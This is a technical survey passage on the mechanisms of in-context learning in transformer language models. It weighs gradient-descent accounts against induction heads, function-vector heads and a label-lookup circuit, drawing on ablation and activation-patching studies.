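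Shen and colleagues also tested one-at-a-time updates and found that these were still less sensitive to order than in-context learning. However, they trained for up to 200 passes through the eight examples and measured sensitivity only every 20 passes. After 20 passes, a model has had ample opportunity to fit all eight examples whatever their order, and sensitivity did fall as training went on. A single pass is the fairer comparison, because a prompt contains each example once. Dai used a single pass, but nobody in this exchange measured its sensitivity to order. The experiment therefore rules out gradient descent on the average loss and many passes of one-at-a-time updates, but not a single pass of one-at-a-time updates.

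### Different outputs from the same examples

Shen and colleagues also compared how the two methods change LLaMA's predictions on four classification tasks, with one to eight examples. In some runs they fine-tuned the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of a single layer, where they guessed an inner model might be. They compared accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens under each method.

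In-context learning and fine-tuning shared fewer of these ten tokens than two runs of in-context learning with the examples reordered. Accuracy usually differed as well. Fine-tuning on so few examples overfits, and it needed hundreds to do well:

| Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 42% | 69% |
| Inference between sentences (CB) | 39% | 72% |
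| Film reviews (SST-2) | 49% | 75% |
| Inference between sentences (RTE) | 36% | 65% |

According to Shen and colleagues, in-context learning reaches comparable accuracy with only a few examples. They suggest the model may recognise the task and draw on what it already knows, which is the Bayesian account.

The accuracy gap is strong evidence against the idea that a prompt is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning on its examples. The token comparison is less informative than it seems, because fine-tuned models with different learning rates and numbers of passes also shared few of their top tokens with one another. By that measure, two runs of gradient descent would often count as different algorithms. The runs on a single value matrix test only two guesses about where an inner model might be, and Shen and colleagues say they could not search all the possibilities.

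### An identity that holds for every transformer

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved an exact equivalence between a prompt and a change of weights in a transformer block (an attention layer followed by an MLP), without dropping the softmax. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output at the query token when the block reads the query alone, and $a_C$ its output when a context $C$ precedes the query. The block multiplies this output by the MLP's first weight matrix $W$, giving $Wa$ without the context and $Wa_C$ with it.

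The aim is to find a change $\Delta W$ that gives the same result without the context, so that $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$. Subtracting $Wa$ from both sides leaves $\Delta W\,a = W(a_C - a)$, and one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $a$ confirms it, because $a^{\top}a = \lVert a \rVert^2$ cancels the denominator. The matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have. It also has the smallest sum of squared entries of any change that works. The only condition is that $a$ is not zero.

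In a real transformer, $a$ also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so the equivalence requires a second change, adding $a_C - a$ to the MLP's output bias. Dherin and colleagues apply both changes block by block through the whole network. In a ten-layer transformer, the outputs with the context matched those with the altered weights to about six decimal places.

With single numbers, the identity is simple arithmetic. If $W = 2$, $a = 1$ and $a_C = 4$, the context changes the product from 2 to 8. Leaving $a$ at 1 and raising $W$ to 8 gives the same product. Any change in one factor can be replaced by a change in the other, so the identity holds for every prompt, including one without examples, and for every set of weights, including random ones. It also holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. The identity therefore can't explain why some networks learn from their prompts,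 since it is equally true of networks that don't.

The altered weights also depend on the query. If another query has $a = 2$ and $a_C = 3$, then $W$ must rise to 3 instead of 8. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one set of weights that is used for every query. Dherin and colleagues found that, in a one-layer transformer trained on regression, a single weight change could approximate the exact changes for each query.

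They go on to write the process as gradient descent. Adding the context one token at a time produces a series of weights $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$. If $G_i = W_{i+1} - W_i$ is the change from one to the next, then

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla L_i(W_i), \qquad L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\text{trace}\big(G_i^{\top} W\big)$$

for any step size $h$. In the example with single numbers, raising $W$ from 2 to 8 is a step of size 1 on the loss $L(W) = -6W$. But this loss was worked out from the step, and it has no minimum, since it keeps falling as $W$ grows. A misleading prompt that ruins the model's answers would also be a step down a loss of this kind. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of additive changes can take this form. They also stress that the network never computes the altered weights.

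Calling the steps gradient descent is meaningful only if the loss is defined independently of them and measures success at the task. Dherin and colleagues find such a loss in one case, a linear attention layer with specially chosen weights. There, the implied change is a least-squares gradient step, as in von Oswald's construction. They also found that the implied changes in a transformer trained on regression reduced error on new queries much as fine-tuning did, and pointed in similar directions to the fine-tuning updates. Both results concern regression, so Shen's distinction applies to them, and neither shows what happens in a model trained on text.

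### A test inside the model

An error signal in the activations of a pretrained model would be better evidence. If the model runs gradient descent on its examples and, partway through the network, still favours "foo" for a complaint labelled "bar" in the prompt, its activations should encode the difference between this prediction and the label. Later layers should use this difference to correct their answer to the final question, and the difference should shrink as they do. In von Oswald's construction, the shrinking targets encode this difference. But any network that refines its predictions would show a shrinking error, so researchers would also have to alter the encoded error and show that the final answer changes as it would under a gradient step.

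No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have found such an error in a pretrained language model. The most direct attempt is *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026), which builds on an effect from the psychology of language. After reading "gave the ball to the child", people and language models become more likely to use the same structure again instead of "gave the child the ball". The effect is stronger when the verb rarely occurs in the structure they have just read. Zhou, McCoy and Frank had argued in 2025 that this pattern shows in-context learning is driven by errors, since more surprising examples have more influence.

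Larger updates after more surprising examples can result from either gradient descent or Bayesian inference. For a slot machine with $w$ wins in $m$ pulls, the Bayesian estimate of the expected payoff is $(w+1)/(m+2)$, which is 0.67 after three wins in four pulls. Another win raises this to 0.71, while a loss, which is more surprising, lowers it to 0.57. Behaviour in general doesn't settle whether models perform gradient descent. For example, *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning resembles both classifiers trained by gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

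In the 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues therefore examined the activations of three Llama models. They averaged the activations at the verb over ten prompts with the same verb and structure, and added the resulting vector to the activations for a sentence without context. From the middle layers onwards, this shifted the model towards the structure in the prompts. The vector encoded how strongly the verb prefers one structure, and reversing that preference in the vector reversed its influence on the size of the effect. The vector also encoded an error signal, the mismatch between the verb's preference and the structure in the prompt. But the model did not use this signal when it processed the new sentence, and the vectors did not reproduce the stronger effect of surprising examples. The full model may still use an error signal elsewhere, because a vector added at one position leaves out much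 of what attention does with the original prompt.

An older experiment found an error that a model does use, though of a different kind. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B play a simple game in which it made two choices in a row and then received a reward. They looked for the temporal-difference error, a standard signal in reinforcement learning:

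$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the learner expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward it receives, $s'$ is the state it reaches, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. To search the residual stream, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a small number of active features. One feature in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with $\delta$. Switching it off made Llama play worse and made its choices less like those of a learner that uses $\delta$. Switching off an unrelated feature did not make its choices less like those of such a learner.

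This satisfies part of the test, since the model represents something close to an error and depends on it. But $\delta$ compares expected and received reward from one move to the next, while the test is about how the error on labelled examples changes from layer to layer. Demircan and colleagues did not show that later layers reduce the error.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts at a task and their scores. They proved that attention with suitable weights can combine the attempts in much the same way as REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that follows a gradient of the expected reward. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. They also found that real language models attend more to attempts with higher scores, but one would expect the same of a model that simply copies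 the best attempts.

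## How much of in-context learning in language models depends on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads only in small models. Their evidence about large models was mostly that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves. Other researchers have since ablated these heads in pretrained language models, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment the smaller models fell to chance, while in another the damage was no greater than from ablating random heads. Another kind of attention head, which carries information about the task from the examples to the end of the prompt, explains part of the difference.

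### Heads that carry the task

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model answers "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model compresses the examples into a single vector and can then do without them. Their procedure has two steps:

1. Run the model on the examples followed by an unrelated query, such as "Plum →". Save the residual stream at the last arrow after one of the middle layers.
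2. Run the model on "Corn →" with no examples. At the same layer, replace the vector at the arrow with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.

The saved vector contains nothing about corn, and in the second run the model has no access to the apple and the lime. Yet this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, compared with 10–20% for the query alone. The test covered 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights.

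Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples mapped each letter to the next one in the alphabet (a → b) and the vector came from a capitalisation task (a → A), the model wrote the capital 77% of the time, even though it could still attend to the examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that supply this information. They started from prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. Then they replaced the output of one head, $a$, with $\bar a$, its average output over intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

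$$\text{score}(a) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\; a := \bar a) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

If the replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.26, the head scores 0.06. A function-vector head has a high average score over many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and Todd and colleagues built its function vectors from the top ten. Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave only 9.5%. In Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, 100 of the 5,120 heads were enough to raise accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. (These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten examples.)

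The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it. Adding the vector in late layers has little effect, which suggests that it causes later layers to compute the answer rather than containing the answer itself.

GPT-J learned about antonyms, capitals and French in training, so in such tasks the vector may only select something the model can already do. The Bayesian account would predict this, and the task vectors in Gibson's Markov-chain networks worked this way. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence about how a model learns an arbitrary pairing such as foo and bar.

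*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) compares Hendel's vectors with Todd's and finds that they carry similar information, mostly at the colon just before the answer. But in Google's newer Gemma 3 models, function vectors failed to evoke tasks without examples. It is not yet settled how a network builds such a vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples.

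### Ablating one kind of head while sparing the other

Function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, so the two are easy to confuse. Yin and Steinhardt gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the two top-2% groups overlapped by 5–15%.

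Heads' induction and function-vector scores are still correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, a function-vector head at that level would rank roughly 50th to 100th for induction. Removing the top 10% of induction heads would remove it too, and the experimenter might then attribute the lost accuracy to the loss of induction.

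Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations, but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads.

Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. The difference between the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally. Without the exclusion rule, removing induction heads had done more harm than removing random ones, so much of that harm probably came from heads that scored high on both measures.

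The in-context score, by contrast, fell more after removing induction heads than after removing function-vector heads in models with more than about 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew.

The exclusion rule spares any head that both copies and carries the task. If few-shot learning depended on those heads, the rule would favour function vectors by hiding the contribution of copying. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also greatly impaired few-shot learning, which is hard to explain if the two functions have to work together.

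A larger gap in the evidence is that the function-vector score, like the induction score, could miss a head that matches by meaning. The function-vector score uses a head's average output over many queries. In the foo-and-bar task, a head that copies the right label supports "foo" for half of the queries and "bar" for the other half, so its average output favours neither, and it could score low on both measures even if it is essential to the task.

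### Sequences that can only be predicted by copying

Induction heads matter far more in the experiments of Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*. They built long sequences by arranging chunks of random tokens, such as "abc", "bca" and "cba", in random order. In "bca" the token after c is a, but in "cba" it is b. Looking up what followed c earlier in the sequence therefore gives both tokens, so a model also has to identify which kind of chunk it is in.

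Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences. When Saanum and colleagues set the output of all induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance. The 3-billion-weight model still beat chance but did much worse than before. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no damage.

Induction heads in early layers attended to all the tokens that had followed c, while some in later layers learned during the sequence to attend to those from the right kind of chunk. These later heads depend on information about context that other heads pass to them. When Saanum and colleagues removed a previous-token head from one layer of the 1.5-billion-weight model, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the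 right chunk.

The same later heads can help with ordinary text. In a passage that mentions San Antonio, San Francisco and then the Alamo, one of them attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco" at the next "San", while an early induction head attended about equally to both.

These results are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's because the tasks are so different. Every predictable token in Saanum and colleagues' sequences is a copy of something earlier, so a network without copying heads has little basis for predicting it. In many of Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, the answer doesn't occur in the prompt. Saanum and colleagues also didn't exclude function-vector heads from their ablation, and they replaced head outputs with zeros instead of averages, so the ablation may have done some damage unrelated to copying.

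### What the in-context score leaves out

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, measured the effects of both kinds of ablation in three models in the 3-billion-weight class. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The second, a "grown" model, started with four layers and reached 36 as blocks of its layers were repeatedly copied during training. The third, a "looped" model, had 28 layers and ran eight of them twice. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

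In all three models, with the same exclusion rule, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the in-context score more. So the reversal that Yin and Steinhardt reported also occurs in models trained in quite different ways.

Kapl and colleagues then plotted the loss at each position in a text after removing 9% of the heads. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by roughly the same amount everywhere, while removing induction heads raised it more at later positions. An invented example shows how these patterns affect the score, which is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th.

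| Heads removed (invented figures) | Extra loss at 50th token | Extra loss at 500th token | Change in in-context score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.10 |

Function-vector heads matter more at both positions in this example, but the subtraction cancels their effect. Similarly, in Kapl's ordinary transformer, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for late tokens. Induction heads became more important late in the text only in the grown and looped models.

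Much of the disagreement between Olsson's and Yin's conclusions therefore comes from the choice of measure. If removing a head lowers the in-context score, that shows only that the removal does more damage late in a text than early, not that the head drives in-context learning. The overlap between the two kinds of head explains most of the remaining disagreement about few-shot accuracy.

Training still matters under either explanation. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger numbers of induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How much in-context learning depends on induction heads therefore varies, even among models of similar depth trained on the same text.

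### Which heads form first

In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found strong induction heads from around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared and improved throughout training. Function-vector heads can't easily explain the early part of that rise, because they had barely begun to form by then.

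Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that copying is a stepping stone, an easy mechanism that training later replaces with a better one. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so a head doesn't have to go through this stage. A direct test, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work, would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

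Growing a network by copying its layers can also multiply the heads it already has. Kapl and colleagues traced the origins of the 12 strongest induction heads in their grown model and found that ten descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. Function-vector heads again appeared later than induction heads.

A model can have strong induction heads without depending on them, so a high copying score alone does not show that the model relies on a head. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) separates having such heads from depending on them by comparing models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights, trained with matched amounts of computation under four regimes called baseline, induction, anti and balanced. In each model, the ablation zeroes the 2% of heads per layer with the highest copying scores and compares the drop in few-shot performance with the drop from zeroing the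 same number of random heads.

### A circuit for labelling sentences

Scores and ablations identify heads that matter, but they don't explain how those heads produce an answer together. Gao and Gao traced the whole process for the foo-and-bar task in three base models: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They describe it as a lookup in a small memory that the model builds inside the prompt:

1. **Writers.** About twenty heads in the middle layers attend from each label back to the sentence before it. They add the sentence's class, such as complaint or compliment, to the residual stream at the label.
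2. **Slots.** The residual stream at each label then holds two facts, the label itself and the class of its sentence. Gao and Gao call it a slot.
3. **Readers.** At the final arrow, other heads work out the class of the last sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare this with the class in each slot and copy the labels from the slots that match.
4. **Gate.** A signal at the final arrow records whether any label has appeared more than once. If none has, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy no label.
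5. **Brakes.** About two dozen heads lower the probability of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

To test each step, Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that differed in only one place. They copied selected activations from one prompt into the other and recorded the change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen, with twelve examples and invented labels, the margin was about 0.7 nats, so the right label was about twice as probable as the wrong one.

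The first tests concern what a slot holds. If the class determines where the readers attend and the label is what they copy, changing a sentence should affect them through the keys, and swapping the labels should affect them through the values. The table shows the results for the eight readers in Qwen with the sharpest attention.

| Change to the prompt | Full change in margin | Through the eight readers' keys | Through their values |
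|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Both results agree with the account. As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, which moved the margin by only 0.08 nats. The slot may contain other information about the sentence, but only its class affects the answer.

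Two heads account for much of Qwen's ability to classify the last sentence. Copying only their outputs from a prompt whose last sentence belonged to the other class produced 40% of the effect of changing the sentence itself. In SmolLM3 and Llama, this ability is spread over more heads.

### Many weak readers

Removing twenty reader heads lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, enough to eliminate its preference for the right label. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed the margin by only 0.02 nats. Removing any single reader head lowered it by at most 0.09 nats, so someone who tested heads one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered much.

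Gao and Gao argue that many heads are needed because each one's output is too weak. No head contributed more than 0.2 nats to the margin directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Weak output cannot be the only reason, though, because amplifying a few readers did not fully replace the others. Removing 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on one set of labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of this loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The removed readers must therefore supply something that the other three lack. Why training spread the work across so many heads remains unexplained.

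Removing 24 of the brakes had the opposite effect, raising the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The model then answered more confidently but favoured whichever label came last. Few-shot accuracy on prompts in a fixed order could therefore be misleading about what such heads do.

### How the gate works

Because softmax attention always has to go somewhere, a reader with nothing to copy attends to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Suppose two matching slots each have a score of 2, two other slots have a score of 0, and the sink has a score of 4. Leaving out all other positions, the matching slots get

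$$\frac{2e^2}{2e^2 + 2e^0 + e^4} \approx 0.21$$

of the attention. If the gate lowers the sink's score from 4 to 1, their share rises to 0.76, although their own scores haven't changed. In three of Qwen's readers, adding the gate signal to a prompt without repeated labels lowered the sink's score, relative to the matching slots, by 1.75 to 3.65. Random signals of the same size moved it by at most 0.2.

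The signal comes partly from 16 heads in early layers that attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label. Removing these heads moved the signal about halfway from its value for repeated labels to its value for unrepeated ones. Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from. The readers' queries carry only part of the gate's effect on the answer. When they removed the signal from the queries of twenty readers, only a quarter to a third of the effect disappeared.

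Gao and Gao also investigated why a gate would form. A transformer with 3.4 million weights, trained from scratch on an artificial version of the task, developed slots and readers but no gate. In its training data, copying the matching label was always right, whether or not labels repeated. They then changed the data so that prompts without repeated labels had unpredictable answers. Four of five training runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate.

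### Why a standard induction score misses the readers

The readers follow the general rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed for fuzzy matching, and Gao and Gao describe them as induction heads that match a class instead of a token. Their work therefore provides direct causal evidence, for this task, for the fuzzy version of the induction account, which Olsson and colleagues could support only with examples.

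In Llama, removing the 16 heads with the highest standard induction scores raised the margin by about one nat. These heads had kept the middle-layer readers attending to the attention sink, and without them the readers attended to the slots. A researcher who chose heads to ablate by the standard score alone would conclude that induction heads impair in-context learning in Llama, and would miss the heads that do the matching and copying.

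Yin and Steinhardt's main result is that few-shot accuracy hardly depends on heads that copy repeated random tokens and carry little task information. They did not test whether it depends on heads that match by meaning. Their tasks were also more varied than sentence labelling and included translating words into French, which a circuit that copies labels from the prompt can't do when the translation isn't in the prompt.

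### How complete the circuit is

To test whether they had found enough of the network, Gao and Gao kept a set of heads active at the final arrow and replaced the output of every other head there. A set of 79 heads in Qwen preserved about 60% of the margin. They later added 110 heads they had found with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food". The resulting 189 heads, about a sixth of the total, gave a margin 0.9 to 1.3 nats higher than the intact model's, while random sets of the same size lost 0.6 to 1.0 nats.

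Discarding the other heads raises the margin above the intact network's because many of them normally reduce it. The test is good evidence that the remaining 189 heads can produce the answer, but they do not reproduce the network's normal balance between heads that raise the margin and heads that lower it. The test also leaves every earlier position untouched, so the complete network still builds the slots there.

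The memory can store a completely new pairing of a class with foo, but only if the network already represents the class. The models never learned labels that depended on the third letter of a word or on word parity, however many examples they received. In such cases the readers work, but the writers have nothing useful to store. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the activations by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%.

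The same components occur in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With flipped labels, the larger models follow the examples more, as Wei and colleagues found, and the brakes suppress the ordinary meaning of the labels more strongly, with their combined effect growing from 1.7 to 4.0 nats over this range. So this change in behaviour doesn't require a new component that only large models have.

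Checkpoints of the OLMo-2 models show when these abilities appear during training. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models both copied repeated labels at the earliest checkpoint tested. By 42 billion tokens, the larger model had learned to withhold a label when none repeated, while the smaller one learned this somewhere between 315 and 839 billion. Matching by class appeared last in the larger model, by 630 billion tokens, and never appeared in the smaller one. Each measurement used only 30 prompts, so the order is more reliable than the exact times.

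### Failed predictions and limits

Some of Gao and Gao's predictions failed. They fitted a formula for how much attention each reader head gives to matching slots, using prompts with twelve examples. The formula worked fairly well for prompts with one example per label, but with eighteen examples it predicted too much attention for over 90% of heads. Each reader head seems to have a nearly fixed amount of attention for matching slots, so additional matches share it. It is not known why the amount is fixed.

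The researchers also expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, because a bias towards recent labels hurts performance on such prompts. The brakes stayed about the same, and the model instead came to depend about three times as much on its readers. In another test, they predicted that removing the seven heads that write most directly to the answer would worsen performance by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The estimated effect was 0.16 nats, with a margin of error that included zero.

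The links between the parts also vary by model. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels reduces the gate signal in all three models, but the margin changes as the account predicts only in Qwen. Llama's gate is also much weaker than Qwen's, as Llama still gives a label in 67% of prompts where none repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

The detailed tests cover two-class labelling of short sentences, with at most twelve examples except in the failed test, which used eighteen. The largest model has 8 billion weights. Gao and Gao did not study instructions, long tasks or labelling with many classes.

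## Whether induction heads and gradient descent are the same computation

Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that an induction head is a special case of gradient descent on the prompt, even though the head looks up what followed a token earlier and gradient descent learns from errors. This is exactly true for a single gradient step from zero weights. With more steps, or when the same token has been followed by different tokens, the two can give different answers.

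### An induction head as one gradient step

In the text "A B C A", a first layer joins each token to its predecessor, which gives three pairs of (previous token, next token): (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A). Each pair can serve as a training example, with the previous token as the input $x_i$ and the next token as the target $y_i$. If the tokens are one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else, the dot product of two tokens is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they differ.

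A second layer takes one gradient step on the squared error of a linear model $W$. With $W = 0$ at the start and $\eta/N = 1$, the step gives

$$W = \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top} = BA^{\top} + CB^{\top} + AC^{\top}$$

The last token of the text is A, so the model applies $W$ to A:

$$WA = B\,(A \cdot A) + C\,(B \cdot A) + A\,(C \cdot A) = B$$

The output is the token that followed A, which is also what an induction head would output. The parts correspond too, with the previous tokens as the keys, the next tokens as the values, and the current token as the query.

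The experimental support comes from the two-layer network trained on regression, not text. Its first layer joined each $x$ to the $y$ that came after it, and its loss then matched that of one gradient step. Positions in a language model can't attend to later ones, so the previous-token head instead carries information about each token forward to the next position. Both mechanisms put the two halves of a pair in one vector.

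The agreement between the two procedures depends on starting gradient descent from $W = 0$. The model then outputs zero for every input, so its error on each pair, $y_i - Wx_i$, is $y_i$, and the first step stores the targets unchanged.

### Where the two part

Now suppose that B followed A the first time and D followed it later. A single gradient step on all the pairs together adds up both successors and returns B + D. The alternative is to update after each pair, using the error that remains:

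$$W \leftarrow W + (y_i - Wx_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

After the first pair, $WA = B$. At the second pair the error is $D - B$, and adding it gives $B + (D - B) = D$, so the new successor overwrites the old one. This update is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Von Oswald and colleagues contrast their construction with a layer by Schlag and colleagues (2021) that has this rule built in.

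| Procedure | Output for A after the first pair | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| One step on all pairs so far | B | B + D |
| Average of the stored successors | B | ½B + ½D |
| Pair by pair, full correction | B | D |
| Pair by pair, half correction | ½B | ¼B + ½D |

Repeated gradient descent steps on all the pairs, with a small enough step size, also converge to ½B + ½D, so an even split could come from either a lookup that averages or gradient descent that has run for a long time.

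A second step of gradient descent can change the prediction when inputs are similar but not identical. Suppose that "Rex" followed "dog" and "Tom" followed "cat", and that the vectors for "dog" and "cat" have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. One step with $\eta/N = 1$ returns Tom + 0.6 Rex for "cat", because the stored "dog" partly matches. The model therefore predicts 0.6 too much Rex for "cat" and, likewise, 0.6 too much Tom for "dog". The second step subtracts both errors from the prediction for "cat", with the "dog" error scaled by the similarity of 0.6.

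| Gradient steps | Output for "cat" |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tom + 0.6 Rex |
| 2 | 0.64 Tom |
| 3 | Tom + 0.22 Rex |
| 4 | 0.87 Tom |

The output approaches Tom alone. A lookup that repeats the first step returns the same mixture every time, because it never compares its output with what it stored. It can reduce the mixture only by using keys that distinguish cats from dogs more sharply.

### Softmax attention as a similarity-weighted average

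The one-step formula uses linear attention. With the softmax, the head's output before its final projection is

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}\, v_i}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}}$$

which is an average of the stored values $v_i$, with more weight on those whose keys resemble the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, where a kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Nadaraya and Watson each proposed it in 1964 as a way to predict from nearby data points.

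A softmax head outputs a weighted average of values, so its output can't fall outside their range. For the earlier pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the right answer to a query of 3 is 6, but no weighted average of 2 and 4 exceeds 4. This helps explain why von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head did worse at regression than one gradient step. Two heads can avoid this limit if the network subtracts one head's output from the other's, which allows negative weights. A single head's average is enough for copying a token or a label.

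In October 2025, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh showed in *Softmax > Linear* that a softmax head can also be interpreted as a gradient step when the task is classification. Each prompt contained 100 labelled points scattered over a sphere and divided into five classes, which were new in every prompt. A single attention layer had to label one more point.

Their derivation starts from cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. At $W = 0$, the model gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$, so the error on an example is its label minus $1/C$ for every class. The $1/C$ terms shift every class's score equally, so they cancel in the final softmax, again leaving only the stored labels.

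They then replace the dot product with a kernel that falls off with distance, $e^{-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. This is equivalent to gradient descent on a linear model of transformed inputs. For vectors of length 1, $\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x \cdot x'$, so the kernel is a constant times $e^{x \cdot x'/\sigma^2}$, the term that softmax attention computes. The prediction becomes

$$\hat y = \text{softmax}\left( c\; \frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}/\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}/\sigma^2}} \right)$$

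Training sets only two numbers, the scale $c$ and the width $\sigma$. The width determines how local the average is. If two stored points have dot products of 0.9 and 0.5 with the query, $\sigma^2 = 1$ gives them weights of 0.60 and 0.40, while $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ gives them 0.98 and 0.02.

Trained layers closely matched this formula from prompt to prompt, both in their loss and in the probability they gave the right class. Most of them attended to the points nearest the query and copied their labels, much as an induction head with fuzzy matching would. Others attended to the most distant points and ruled out their labels.

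The match doesn't favour gradient descent over lookup, because the formula describes both. The denominator also fits gradient descent awkwardly. Dragutinović and colleagues treat it as a learning rate that adapts to the context, but it also depends on the query, whereas ordinary gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every query. In kernel smoothing, the denominator just makes the weights add up to one. Dragutinović and colleagues leave multi-layer networks, where the two accounts could differ, to future work.

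### What real heads do with a repeated token

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on small networks in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences where each token depends on the previous two. In their theory, the second layer compares the last two tokens with every earlier pair of adjacent tokens and weights the token after each pair by $e^{\beta m}$, where $m$ is the number of tokens that match. With $\beta = 2$, a pair that matches on both tokens counts $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much as a pair that matches on one. When $\beta$ is very large, only full matches count, and the head returns the tokens that followed them, in proportion to how often each occurred there. If B and D each followed a full match once, the head returns ½B + ½D.

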